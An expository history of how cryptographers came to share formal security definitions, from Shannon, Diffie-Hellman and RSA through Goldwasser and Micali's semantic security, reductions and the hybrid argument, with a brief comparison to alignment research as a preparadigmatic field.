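# How cryptographers came to agree on security definitions, and whether alignment research has the same conditions

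## What did cryptographers come to agree on?

Cryptography is the study of how to protect information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. For most of its history, some people designed ciphers, others broke them, and nobody could state exactly what a good cipher had to achieve. Between 1976 and about 2000, academic cryptographers worked out such statements, which they call security definitions, and came to share them. Rogaway, who wrote several of the definitions and so is not a neutral judge, argues in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that this changed the field more than any new algorithm, proof or technology.

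### Keys, ciphers and signatures

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext. The general method is usually public, but the users keep a key secret. The key is a string of digits that selects one transformation from an enormous number of possible ones, and anyone who has it can reverse that transformation. In conventional encryption, the sender and receiver use the same key, so one of them must first get it to the other by a safe route, such as a courier.

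Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, saw that this was impractical for large computer networks. A thousand users form 499,500 pairs, and each pair would need its own key before communicating. They proposed public-key encryption, in which each user generates two matching keys, lists one in a public directory and keeps the other secret. Anybody can encrypt with the public key, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt. Computing the secret key from the public one must be infeasible, which means that it is possible in principle but would take far too much computation in practice. Diffie and Hellman had no usable scheme, but Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon supplied one, RSA. To encrypt a message with RSA, the sender writes it as a number, raises it to a published power and keeps the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two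 large secret primes. Nobody knows an efficient way to reverse this without knowing the primes.

A digital signature uses the two keys the other way round. The signer applies the secret key to a message, and anyone can check the result with the public key. Diffie and Hellman wanted signatures that even the recipient could not forge. They had in mind a dishonest stockbroker who invents a client's orders to cover his own trades, and a client who disowns a real order after it loses money.

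### A scheme stood until somebody broke it

Diffie and Hellman also described how cryptographers had judged their own work in the past. Early writers counted the possible keys and concluded that a cipher with an enormous number of them was safe, a mistake that even the algebraist Cardano made. So many of these ciphers were broken that cryptographers turned away from mathematical arguments for security and relied on trial by attack instead. Skilled people attacked a system under conditions that favoured them, and if it survived, users trusted it. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, describes the routine that followed, in which cryptographers recognised a problem, devised a scheme, waited for attacks, revised the scheme when attacks came, and waited again. The search for RSA went much the same way. Rivest (2026) recalls in *On the growth of cryptography* that he and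 Shamir proposed many methods and Adleman broke most of them.

A scheme's survival under attack is evidence of its strength, but survival also depends on how much effort the attackers made. It also doesn't establish what an attack must achieve before everyone has to call the scheme broken.

Diffie and Hellman had settled part of this. They classified attacks by whether the attacker has only ciphertext, has some matching plaintexts and ciphertexts, or can have messages of its choice encrypted, and they advised judging systems against the stronger kinds of attack. This was an adversary model, though they did not call it one. They did not define a successful attack as precisely.

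In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, identified what this left out. A scheme can be hard to reverse on random numbers but easy on English sentences, or it can hide a message as a whole but reveal facts about it. They compared schemes such as RSA to a handkerchief over a man's face, which hides his identity from strangers but not from his mother, and still lets the strangers see his height and hair colour. Richard Lipton had already found a leak of this kind in a method that Shamir, Rivest and Adleman designed for playing poker over the telephone with encrypted cards. He pointed out that a player could easily compute one bit of information about a card that should have stayed hidden. Such a leak can matter even if the card is never decrypted, since knowing its suit or colour may be enough to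 spoil the game.

### The three parts of a definition

Cryptographers came to agree that they should write down what counts as failure before designing a scheme. A security definition now has three standard parts: what the scheme does, what the adversary may do, and when the adversary wins.

One part of the definition describes what the scheme does in terms of inputs and outputs. A public-key encryption scheme, for example, consists of three procedures, which generate a pair of keys, encrypt messages and decrypt them. Decrypting an encrypted message must return the original. Rogaway insists on keeping this description separate from security. He gives the example of a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one, say from 100 bits to 200, in the hope that the output will look random. A function that always outputs 200 zeros fits the input-output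 description, so it counts as a pseudorandom generator, and the rest of the definition is needed to show that it is worthless.

The adversary model specifies how much computing time the attacker has, what it may see and what it may ask for. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, the journal version of the same work, took a wiretapper as their adversary. The wiretapper knows the encryption method, the public key and which messages are likely, and it sees the ciphertext. It cannot alter messages in transit or ask the receiver to decrypt anything, and its computing time is limited (technically, to polynomial time). A scheme that resists this wiretapper may well fail against a more powerful attacker. When the model is explicit, two people who disagree about whether such a scheme is secure can see that they are making claims about different adversaries.

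Cryptographers usually define what counts as a win for the adversary by describing a game, an imagined experiment in which the adversary interacts with the scheme under set rules. The adversary's advantage measures how much better it does than it would by guessing. The 1982 paper already used the term. If some yes-or-no fact about the message holds with probability p, at least one half, anyone can be right with probability p by always guessing that it holds. An adversary has an "ε advantage" in that paper if the ciphertext lets it be right with probability greater than p + ε. Today, advantage is more commonly defined as the difference between the probabilities that the adversary gives a certain answer in two versions of a game. For the generator that outputs only zeros, one version supplies the generator's output and the other supplies truly random bits. An adversary that answers "generator"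 whenever it sees 200 zeros has an advantage of 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is almost exactly 1.

### "Yes" or "no"

The journal paper contains a test for encryption that became the standard one. With two very short messages it runs like this:

1. The experimenter generates a pair of keys and gives the adversary the public one.
2. The adversary names two messages of equal length. Here they are "yes" and "no", with padding to make the lengths match.
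3. The experimenter tosses a fair coin, encrypts "yes" on heads or "no" on tails, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary says which message it was.

An adversary's advantage is the probability that it answers "yes" when the message was "yes", minus the probability that it answers "yes" when the message was "no". An adversary that ignores the ciphertext is right half the time and has an advantage of 0, while one that is always right has an advantage of 1.

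Now suppose that encryption is deterministic, so that the same message under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. RSA as first described works this way. In a toy example, the public key is n = 33 with the power 3, and the message is 2 for "yes" or 4 for "no". Because the key is public, the adversary can encrypt both messages itself. "Yes" gives 2³ = 8, and "no" gives 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 31 when divided by 33. If the experimenter hands over 8, the answer is "yes"; if 31, "no". The two ciphertexts always differ, because the receiver has to be able to tell the messages apart. So the adversary wins every time, with advantage 1, without finding the secret key or factoring n. The same attack works when n is hundreds of digits long, and it works against every other deterministic public-key scheme, so no such scheme can meet the definition.

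The attack that makes RSA fail the guessing game also works on any real message that comes from a short list, such as a vote or a bid in round numbers. A designer cannot know in advance which lists users will draw from, so it is reasonable to let the adversary pick the messages in the game. Goldwasser and Micali also proved that any scheme that passes the game has a property they called semantic security: whatever an adversary with limited computing time can work out about a message from the ciphertext, it could have worked out without the ciphertext. Semantic security is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by secrecy, but the two-message game is far easier to use in a proof.

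### Meeting the definition by reduction

Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme makes encryption random, so that every message has many possible ciphertexts. A number is a square modulo n if it is the remainder of some x² after division by n. When n is the product of two secret primes, a quick test identifies half of the candidates as non-squares. The other half contains equally many squares and non-squares, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell them apart without the primes. The public key is n together with one non-square y from this second half. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks x at random and sends the remainder of x² for a 0 or of yx² for a 1. The receiver, who knows the primes, decrypts by checking which numbers are squares. An adversary can still encrypt "yes" as often as it likes, but it gets fresh numbers each time, so comparing them with the ciphertext doesn't reveal whether the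 message is "yes".

To rule out cleverer attacks, Goldwasser and Micali gave a reduction, a method that turns any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to a problem people believe is hard. Suppose first that messages are a single bit and that some adversary can tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1. Then anyone who wants to know whether a number z from the difficult half is a square can disguise z by multiplying it by a random square, and give the product to the adversary as a ciphertext. The product is a proper encryption of 0 if z is a square and a proper encryption of 1 if it isn't, so the adversary's answer reveals whether z is a square.

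For longer messages, the proof adds a step in which one of the adversary's two messages is changed into the other, one bit at a time. If the adversary's rate of answering "yes" differs by ε between the two messages, and there are ℓ changes along the way, then at least one change must shift the rate by ε/ℓ or more. The strings before and after that change differ in one bit, and the disguised z goes in at that position. The resulting advantage in recognising squares is smaller than ε, but it is still more than the hardness assumption allows. So if recognising squares is hard, no adversary within the time limit does appreciably better than guessing.

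Cryptographers call this approach provable security. They state a definition, give a scheme, and prove by reduction that the scheme meets the definition. The proof can also put a numerical limit on an attacker's chance of success. Rogaway (2016), in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography*, gives an example for message authentication codes, short tags that let a receiver check where a message came from. One standard method builds the tags from AES, a widely used cipher. If an attacker obtains tags for a billion one-kilobyte messages, the probability of forging a tag for another message is at most 2⁻⁵⁵ plus a term for any weakness in AES itself.

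### How far the agreement went

Cryptographers agreed on the three-part form, and for the common goals they also agreed on particular definitions. Convergence here means that most researchers, textbooks and standards use the same definition for the same goal. It did not lead every cryptographer to work on proofs, and Rogaway estimates that provable security accounts for roughly half of the papers at the leading conferences. Better evidence of convergence comes from cryptanalysts, who break ciphers and have the least stake in proofs. A block cipher scrambles fixed-size chunks of data under a key, and cryptanalysts used to find an attack on one convincing only if it recovered the key. Rogaway says they have come to accept the theorists' definition, under which the attacker need only tell the cipher apart from a random shuffling of the possible chunks.

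Cryptographers agreed on definitions for one goal at a time, and some took a long time. Authenticated encryption, which hides a message and detects tampering with it, was not defined until about 2000, although practitioners had wanted it for decades. Rogaway thinks the main reason for the delay is that nobody noticed there was anything to define. People assumed they could use a method for privacy together with a method for authenticity, but some ways of combining the two do not work. He also believes that definitions emerge, change and fall out of use more often than people think.

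Cryptographers never proved that the underlying problems are hard, as Goldwasser and Micali acknowledged. Complexity theorists could not show, for even one of the standard hard problems, that solving it takes more than time proportional to the size of the input. Problems such as factoring were believed to be hard because mathematicians had tried for centuries to find a fast method and failed. Cryptographers therefore still relied on failed attacks as evidence, but the attacks were now aimed at a small number of problems that many people study at once, rather than at each new scheme. A security proof also covers only the adversary in its model. An attacker who measures a real computer's running time, power use or radiation may fall outside the definition.

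### The comparison with alignment research

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. Its practitioners often call it preparadigmatic. The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, and the word applies to a field whose members do not yet share basic concepts, problems and standards of success. Parts of it look like cryptography before 1982: someone proposes a method, someone else finds a way round it, and the two have no common statement of what the method was supposed to guarantee. Rogaway suspected that definitions could change the character of other fields too, though he did not say which. Whether alignment could be one of them depends partly on what made convergence possible in cryptography, and historians of the change have several conditions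 to choose from:

- a formal language, which cryptographers borrowed from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require
- a small community with common venues
- conflict with intelligence agencies
- prestige for breaking schemes
- shared ways of writing and checking proofs
- demand from deployed systems
- public competitions
- textbooks and courses

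## Why could security be defined mathematically at all?

Claude Shannon of Bell Labs wrote a mathematical definition of secrecy more than thirty years before Goldwasser and Micali wrote theirs. It appeared in a confidential report, which he published in 1949 as *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. Hardly anyone could meet his definition in practice. To define a more practical kind of secrecy, cryptographers had to state what it means for a computation to take too long, and they learned how from complexity theory.

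### Perfect secrecy

Shannon imagined an enemy who has unlimited time and manpower, knows the cipher, and knows in advance how likely each message is. A cipher has perfect secrecy if no ciphertext the enemy could intercept changes any of these probabilities.

Ordinary ciphers fail this test quickly. The Caesar cipher moves every letter the same secret number of places along the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys. Shannon took some English text in this cipher and calculated how likely the enemy should consider each possible reading after each letter. After one letter, the enemy knew no more about the message than before. After three, only four readings were still reasonably likely, and after five, only the correct one was left.

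Perfect secrecy is possible. Suppose the only messages are "yes" and "no", and the sender and receiver have secretly tossed a coin beforehand. On heads, 0 stands for "yes" and 1 for "no"; on tails, it is the other way round. An enemy who intercepts a 0 learns nothing, because either message would have produced a 0 half the time. For a longer message, the sender and receiver need one toss for every bit. The list of tosses is the key, so the key is as long as the message. Cryptographers call this scheme a one-time pad.

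Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. For any ciphertext the enemy might intercept, each possible message must have some key that turns it into that ciphertext, because otherwise the enemy could rule the message out. Two messages cannot share such a key, or the receiver would not know which one was sent. A message of a million random bits therefore needs a key of a million bits. Reusing the key for another message does not help, since the two messages together amount to one longer message. Shannon thought perfect secrecy suited letters between the highest levels of command, or cases with very few possible messages, but he saw that the amount of key was a serious disadvantage for large volumes of correspondence.

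Shannon also knew that most ciphers protected their users by making messages laborious to decipher. With more than about 50 letters of text in a simple substitution cipher, nearly always just one English text fits, and the enemy's only difficulty is finding it. He called this kind of protection practical secrecy and noted that two ciphers with equally large keys can take very different amounts of work to solve. But in 1949 there was no general theory of how much work a problem requires.

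### Counting steps

Rivest writes that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns started that theory in 1965, and that Manuel Blum, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp extended it. Hartmanis and Stearns classified problems by how fast the number of steps grows as the input gets longer. Computer scientists came to call an algorithm efficient if it runs in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Trying every n-bit key takes up to 2ⁿ steps, which is not polynomial, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The dividing line is crude (an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient), but it hardly depends on the make of the computer, and an efficient procedure that uses another efficient procedure is still efficient.

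Cook and Karp showed how to prove that one problem is at least as hard as another, even though nobody could prove that either was hard. Cook proved in 1971 that any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time reduces to a single problem in logic. In 1972 Karp did the same for 21 familiar problems, including several about routes, schedules and packing. A fast method for any one of these "NP-complete" problems would give a fast method for all of them.

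Diffie and Hellman had read this work, and their 1976 paper cites Karp's. They separated ciphers that are unconditionally secure, like the one-time pad, from those that are computationally secure. If XMD is a word encrypted with a simple substitution cipher, it could stand for "now", "and" or "the", and no amount of computation can determine which. A computationally secure ciphertext contains enough information to determine both the message and the key, and is secure only because working them out takes too much computation. Diffie and Hellman gave 10¹⁰⁰ instructions as an example of an infeasible computation. They placed the question of how hard a cipher is to break within complexity theory and the analysis of algorithms, which they described as two recent disciplines.

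Later cryptographers replaced "infeasible" with exact terms. In these, n is a security parameter, usually the length of the key:

- A polynomial-time adversary is any attacking procedure, possibly one that tosses coins, whose number of steps stays below some fixed power of n.
- A probability is negligible if, for every fixed power of n, it eventually drops below 1 divided by that power and stays there. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is below 1/n¹⁰ for every n from 59 upwards, and it drops below 1/n¹⁰⁰ later on. But 1/n¹⁰ itself is not negligible.
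- A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given its output on a random input, every polynomial-time adversary has only a negligible probability of finding an input that produces it.

If an adversary repeats an attack a polynomial number of times, and each attempt has a negligible chance of success, its overall chance is still negligible. Cryptographers could therefore chain reductions together without tracking exact numbers.

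Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate for a one-way function. Rivest recounts that in 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and thought it unlikely that anyone but himself would ever know. Derrick Lehmer found in 1903 that they are 89,681 and 96,079. Factoring one ten-digit number doesn't show that multiplication isn't one-way, because the definition concerns how the difficulty of reversing it grows with the length of the number.

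### A correct proof about the wrong messages

By 1979 Michael Rabin had used a reduction to support an encryption scheme. The sender squares the message, divides the result by n, a product of two secret primes, and sends the remainder. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover messages from these remainders can also factor n.

Suppose n = 77 and you have a box that finds square roots modulo 77. You pick 9 at random, square it to get 81, and give the box the remainder, 4. Four numbers have this square: 2, 9, 68 and 75. The box receives only the 4, so its answer can't depend on which of them you started from, and half the time it returns 2 or 75. If it returns 2, you have 9 − 2 = 7 and 9 + 2 = 11, which are the factors of 77. The method still works if the box succeeds on only 1% of squares, because you can try again with new numbers.

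Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, accepted the theorem but showed that it may not protect real messages. English sentences, written as numbers, are a tiny fraction of the numbers below a large n. A box that found a square root only if the root was a sentence would let its owner read everybody's mail without being able to factor n. Given the square of a sentence, the box would return the sentence the owner already had, and given the square of a random number, it would almost certainly return nothing, because none of the roots would be a sentence.

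### The poker leak

The computer scientist Robert Floyd had asked whether two people can play a fair game of poker over the telephone. Shamir, Rivest and Adleman showed that it is impossible if the players have unlimited computing power. They thought it could be done if that power was limited, and in 1979 they described a protocol. A computational definition of security therefore allowed things that Shannon's standard ruled out, which made it more than a weaker substitute for his.

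In Shamir, Rivest and Adleman's protocol, one player encrypts the 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to the other, who deals without being able to see the faces. The dealer returns five cards for the opponent to decrypt. For his own hand, he adds a layer of encryption to five more cards and sends them back. The opponent removes the original layer and returns them for the dealer to decrypt. This requires encryption whose layers can be removed in either order, so they encrypted each card by raising its number to a secret odd power and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime.

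In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, Lipton (2010) recalls noticing the flaw as soon as he had the paper. Modulo a prime, raising a number to an odd power keeps squares as squares and non-squares as non-squares. With the prime 11, for example, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Under the secret power 3, a card numbered 3 becomes 5, also a square, and a card numbered 2 becomes 8, also a non-square. Squares modulo a prime are quick to identify, so the dealer could sort the encrypted cards into two groups and influence who got the aces. Lipton wrote to Rivest, who replied immediately with a repair that stopped the dealer from cheating. The other player could still learn a few bits of information about the dealer's hand, which is enough to win at poker in the long run.

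Lipton published the attack in a workshop volume that few people read. Years later, he says, Goldwasser and Micali told Karp over lunch how much the attack had influenced their thinking about semantic security. This is Lipton's recollection of a compliment to his work, but the 1982 paper supports it. The paper cites his attack in the introduction and presents a new poker protocol as an application.

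The language of complexity theory had been available for a decade by then. Diffie and Hellman had used it to require that nobody could feasibly recover the message. Lipton's attack leaked information without recovering any messages. This gave Goldwasser and Micali a case in which players obviously lost something that mattered, even though the encryption was unbroken by the existing standard.

Goldwasser and Micali narrowed the problem to Gilles Brassard's question of how to send a single bit safely. One idea was to hide the bit at an agreed position in a long random number and encrypt the whole number. But an encryption function can be hard to reverse and still reveal the bit at that position. Donald Johnson suggested choosing the position at random and recording it in the first seven bits of the number. They replied that those seven bits and one other bit might leak, and an adversary would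 then do slightly better than guessing.

### A bit hidden in 77

Their solution encodes the message in whether a number is a square, the same property that leaked in the poker game, but it works modulo a product of two secret primes. With that modulus, the quick test misses one in three non-squares, and the scheme uses only squares and those missed non-squares.

In a small example, the receiver publishes N = 77 and the non-square 6, and keeps the primes 7 and 11 secret. To send a 0, the sender picks a random r and transmits the remainder of r² divided by 77. To send a 1, the sender transmits the remainder of 6r² divided by 77. With r = 2, the bit 0 becomes 4 and the bit 1 becomes 24. To decrypt, the receiver divides by 7. Squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, so 4 decrypts to 0, while 24 leaves 3 and decrypts to 1.

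The three-bit message 101, sent with r = 2, 3 and 5, becomes 24, 9, 73. Even with these tiny numbers, each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts. The scheme was of little practical use because it turns every bit of the message into a number as long as N. But Rogaway points out that the principle that public-key encryption must involve randomness was adopted in practice.

Suppose an outsider knows only 77 and 6 and wants to find out whether 15 is a square modulo 77. She multiplies it by a random square, say 3² = 9, and gets 135, which leaves 58 when divided by 77. She gives 58 to an adversary that can supposedly read encrypted bits. If 15 is a square, 58 is a random encryption of 0; otherwise, it is a random encryption of 1. (In fact 15 is a square, because 13² = 169 leaves 15.) The adversary need not be reliable. She can encrypt many zeros and ones herself to see how often it gives each answer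 for each bit, then submit many copies of 15, each disguised by a new random square, and compare. This reduction doesn't require her to know the factors 7 and 11.

Because the disguise turns any square into a random square, a method for recognising squares modulo a given N that works for most numbers can be made to work for all of them. The problem therefore cannot be hard for a few numbers and easy for the rest.

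Goldwasser and Micali described semantic security as Shannon's perfect secrecy for adversaries with limited computing power. They did not restrict which facts about the message the adversary might seek, so the guarantee covers even facts that no computer could work out from the message itself. Limiting the adversary's computing power made it possible for a single short key to protect many messages.

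### The hybrid argument

Goldwasser and Micali called the step that extends their proof to longer messages a sampling walk. Cryptographers now call it the hybrid argument.

Suppose that an adversary answers "101" for 80% of the encryptions of 101 but for only 20% of the encryptions of 010. We can change 101 into 010 one bit at a time, passing through 001 and then 011. The adversary was not built for these two middle strings, but anyone with the public key can encrypt them thousands of times and count its answers. The rate falls 60 points over three steps, so at least one step must account for 20 points or more. Suppose it falls from 75% for 001 to 35% for 011, which differ only in the middle bit. The outsider then sends the adversary an encryption of 0, her disguised number, and an encryption of 1, in that order. How often it answers "101" shows whether her number is a square.

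The same argument extends the two-message game to an adversary that sees many ciphertexts. The adversary receives encryptions of the q messages in one of two lists, and its advantage in telling the lists apart is ε. Changing one list into the other, one message at a time, takes q steps. The average advantage per step is ε/q, so at least one step must give an advantage of ε/q or more, and that step is an attack on a single encryption. So if no adversary has an advantage above δ against one message, none with similar computing time has an advantage above qδ against q messages.

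This factor of q doesn't matter in the asymptotic theory, since a polynomial multiple of a negligible quantity is still negligible, but it can matter a lot for specific values. If δ is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, and users send 2³⁰ messages, about a billion, the proof guarantees only that the advantage is at most 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand.

Andrew Yao used the hybrid argument in 1982 to study pseudorandom generators. Between the generator's output and a truly random string, he considered intermediate strings that began with bits from the generator and continued with truly random ones. He used them to prove that if no efficient procedure can predict the generator's next bit, then no efficient test can distinguish its output from random bits. The hybrid argument soon became a standard tool, probably because it lets cryptographers study one small change at a time and then add up the effects.

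### One assumption for many schemes

Recognising squares is a specialised problem, and a clever mathematician might solve it. Yao showed that public-key encryption of the same kind is possible with any one-to-one trapdoor function, which is a one-way function that the holder of a secret can reverse. By about 1990, cryptographers had shown that a one-way function without a trapdoor is enough for many other goals, including pseudorandom generators, shared-key encryption and digital signatures.

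In 1989 Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby proved the converse for much of this list. For instance, if shared-key encryption with a key shorter than the message is possible, then one-way functions exist.

The proof for encryption rests on Shannon's counting argument. Suppose the function that takes a key and a message and outputs the ciphertext together with the message is not one-way. Then an adversary can efficiently find a key that encrypts a given message to a given ciphertext. It can win the two-message game by choosing two messages at random and looking for a key that encrypts the first to the ciphertext. If the ciphertext came from the first message, such a key exists. If it came from the second, there is probably no such key, because each key decrypts the ciphertext to only one message and there are far more messages than keys. With 100-bit keys and 120-bit messages, the chance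 of an accidental match is below one in a million. So the security of such a scheme relies on one-way functions even if its designer didn't explicitly use them.

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, explains why theorists wanted a simple assumption. People can form a reasonable opinion on whether some processes are hard to reverse, but they have little basis for judging whether a complicated protocol meets a complicated definition. His example is the zero-knowledge proof, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When the definition was new, researchers wondered whether any hard problem had such a proof. They showed that some do if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldreich says that twenty years later this result was still the only reason to believe that hard problems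 with zero-knowledge proofs exist.

Sharing the assumption that one-way functions exist probably helped the field to cohere. Anyone who proposed a new definition had to ask whether one-way functions were enough to meet it, and everyone could use the answer. Researchers working on signatures and on encryption had a stake in the same conjecture. Rogaway says that early theorists also favoured minimal assumptions as a matter of taste, because these seemed fundamental and beautiful, and that this preference pushed them towards complicated, slow constructions. Also in 1989, however, Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that the usual methods of proof cannot derive public-key agreement from one-way functions alone, so public-key cryptographers went on relying on stronger assumptions.

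### What the language could not settle

Nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. A proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP, by showing that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Lipton lists several hardness assumptions that turned out to be wrong, including the original RSA paper's estimate of how much computation factoring takes.

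Even a proof that P and NP differ would not be enough to prove a cipher secure. NP-completeness concerns the hardest inputs, and a problem can be hard on those but easy on most others. A cipher needs a problem that is hard on nearly all the inputs its users generate at random. Diffie and Hellman discussed basing ciphers on NP-complete problems but recognised that worst-case hardness doesn't make a cipher secure. Cryptanalysts later demonstrated this by breaking schemes based on the knapsack problem, one of Karp's 21 NP-complete problems.

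A formula can also be written in a precise language and still define nothing. In the summer of 1976, Lipton heard Gerry Popek describe a large project to prove that an operating system could not leak data. Popek wrote the security property on the blackboard as a formula of set theory and said the proof would take about two more years. Lipton proved the formula on the spot, because it was true of every function. Popek said they would have to find another formula. Goldwasser and Micali's definition, by contrast, excluded some schemes, including RSA as first described.

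The early definitions also applied only in the limit. A proof that adversaries have a negligible advantage covers all sufficiently large n, but it need not show how large n must be. The definitions don't apply at all to a cipher with a fixed key length, such as the Data Encryption Standard, the US government's cipher from the 1970s. Its key is always 56 bits, so trying every key takes at most 2⁵⁶ attempts, about 72 quadrillion. Because there is no n to increase, it makes no sense to ask whether that number grows polynomially. Rogaway traces this approach to theorists who were used to measuring growth rates, and he and Mihir Bellare later abandoned it in favour of explicit numbers.

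## How large was the early community, and where did it meet?

When Goldwasser and Micali presented their definition of secure encryption in 1982, cryptographers who published openly mostly worked with one another. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Wallerstein (1982) counted only a few dozen researchers, most of them colleagues, and fewer than 100 papers a year. He was writing for a National Academies panel on secrecy in science and did not explain how he had counted, but Hellman and Rivest both briefed the panel, so the figures probably match what insiders believed.

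In *The People Behind the Code*, Fernandez (2014) reports that about 100 people attended the first CRYPTO conference, held at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 1981. Attendance peaked at 500 around the turn of the century and later settled at 300 to 400.

### CRYPTO, Eurocrypt and the IACR

Richard Kemmerer and Allen Gersho of Santa Barbara started CRYPTO with Steve Weinstein of American Express. European cryptographers held a workshop at Burg Feuerstein, a castle in Germany, in the spring of 1982. Kahn (1983), in *The Crypto '82 Conference, Santa Barbara*, writes that there were soon so many conferences so close together that several people at CRYPTO '82 wanted somebody to coordinate them.

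David Chaum, who organised that conference, proposed an international association in his opening remarks. The attendees nominated a committee of seven, which met on the last day and chose the working title International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR). Chaum was the only committee member Kahn listed at a university. Diffie had moved to BNR, a telecommunications laboratory, and most of the others worked for companies. The committee wanted the association to coordinate the dates, places and programmes of meetings and to publish a bulletin, neither of which involved security definitions.

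The committee's membership may also explain why 100 people attended a conference in a field with a few dozen researchers. Many attendees were probably engineers who rarely published and whose employers needed ciphers.

The new association co-sponsored a second European conference in Udine, Italy, in March 1983, where places were limited and went to those who applied first. It went on to run Eurocrypt and Asiacrypt alongside CRYPTO, and it added the *Journal of Cryptology* in 1988 and an online preprint archive in 2000. Theorists didn't have their own cryptography conference until 2004, when the Theory of Cryptography Conference (TCC) first met.

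At Santa Barbara most participants slept in the student dormitories, and Kemmerer told Fernandez that significant discussions took place in the lounges or on walks around the campus. CRYPTO also has a "rump session", an evening of talks lasting a few minutes each. In *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Shafi Goldwasser*, Goldwasser told Rosen (2017) that she and Micali once got Rivest to present their joint work on digital signatures at one of these sessions, and that he wrote his slides there. The work defined a signature scheme as secure if an adversary that can obtain signatures on any documents it likes still cannot sign one more document by itself.

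### STOC and FOCS

Most of the founding definitions first appeared at two general conferences on theoretical computer science: the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), held each spring, and Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), held each autumn. Goldwasser and Micali presented their encryption paper at STOC in 1982, and Yao presented his work on pseudorandom generators at FOCS later that year.

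Goldwasser remembers these conferences as small and intimate. There were no parallel sessions, so people who worked on algorithms or distributed computing sat through the cryptography talks too. STOC accepted the encryption paper on its first submission. She says the audience was friendly, but after talking to people afterwards, she thinks they had no idea what she was talking about. The cryptographers among them were excited.

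Even this baffled audience had useful training. Theorists already knew what polynomial time and reductions were, and they expected authors to define a problem before solving it. Rogaway, who was a graduate student at MIT in the 1980s, says that cryptography there was a branch of theoretical computer science and followed the culture of STOC and FOCS. CRYPTO was also small and sociable, but most of the new definitions came from people trained as theorists, so a small community was not enough by itself to produce them.

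### Blum, his students and their students

Much of this training goes back to one teacher, Manuel Blum at Berkeley. He taught Leonard Adleman, the A in RSA, and later Goldwasser and Micali. In *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, a talk at Berkeley, Goldwasser describes Blum's 1981 number theory course. At the end he covered four cryptography papers: Diffie and Hellman's, the RSA paper, Rabin's, and Shamir's attack on a scheme by Ralph Merkle and Hellman. He also mentioned the paper on mental poker. Goldwasser told Rosen that she knew nothing else about cryptography at the time. She and Micali had not read Shannon, whose definition theirs resembles, and she thinks their ignorance helped.

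Blum also asked the class whether number theory could help with a puzzle. Alice and Bob are divorcing, live in different cities and want to toss a coin over the telephone to decide who gets the dog, but neither trusts the other to report the toss honestly.

Goldwasser proposed that Alice pick a secret number x, raise a public number g to the power x, and send Bob the remainder after division by a prime p. With g = 2 and p = 11, for example, if Alice picks 6, she sends 9, because 2⁶ = 64 leaves 9. Bob guesses whether x is more or less than half of p. Alice then reveals x, and the toss counts as heads if he guessed correctly. She cannot change x afterwards, because 6 is the only power from 1 to 10 that gives 9. With a large prime, nobody knows an efficient way for Bob to work out x. But he might still be able to guess correctly more than half the time, which would make the toss unfair. Goldwasser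 and Micali had a proof that he couldn't, but it contained a bug.

Goldwasser and Micali ran into the same problem in mental poker, and this time they solved it by encoding each bit of a card as a square or a non-square. Blum was away, so they took the result to Karp. He asked about partial information other than the individual bits, and their answer led to semantic security.

They also asked the number theorist D. H. Lehmer, whose father had factored Jevons's number, how he would tell squares from non-squares. Lehmer said he would guess that a small number was a square, because many small numbers are perfect squares, but he added that he was not a betting man. His tip is almost useless for large numbers, because only about √n of the numbers below n are perfect squares. If n has 300 digits, that is roughly one in 10¹⁵⁰.

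Goldwasser went to MIT to work with Rivest and joined the faculty in 1983. Micali followed a semester later, and Oded Goldreich came as a postdoctoral researcher. Goldwasser and Micali taught a cryptography course together, based on Blum's but with their own definitions added. Their early students included Johan Håstad, Joe Kilian and Paul Feldman. Mihir Bellare and Rogaway, who would later rework the definitions for practical use, came slightly after them. Both studied under Micali, who had been Blum's student, and then went to IBM.

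Groups at Stanford and the Weizmann Institute in Israel also mattered. Diffie and Hellman had proposed public-key encryption at Stanford, where Merkle was Hellman's student, so some of the problems Blum taught came from that group. The Weizmann Institute became a second center for the MIT approach. Shamir worked there and visited Rivest at MIT, and Goldreich and Goldwasser later joined its faculty.

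Most of this history comes from Goldwasser's memory more than thirty years later, in an interview with Rosen, whom she had once taught. The published papers do confirm that work on mental poker led to the work on encryption.

### The paper that referees kept rejecting

Goldwasser and Micali had a harder time with their next big idea, zero-knowledge proofs. The idea grew out of their poker protocol, in which players proved at the end that they had played fairly by revealing the factors of their secret numbers. Goldwasser and Micali wanted a way to prove this without revealing the factors.

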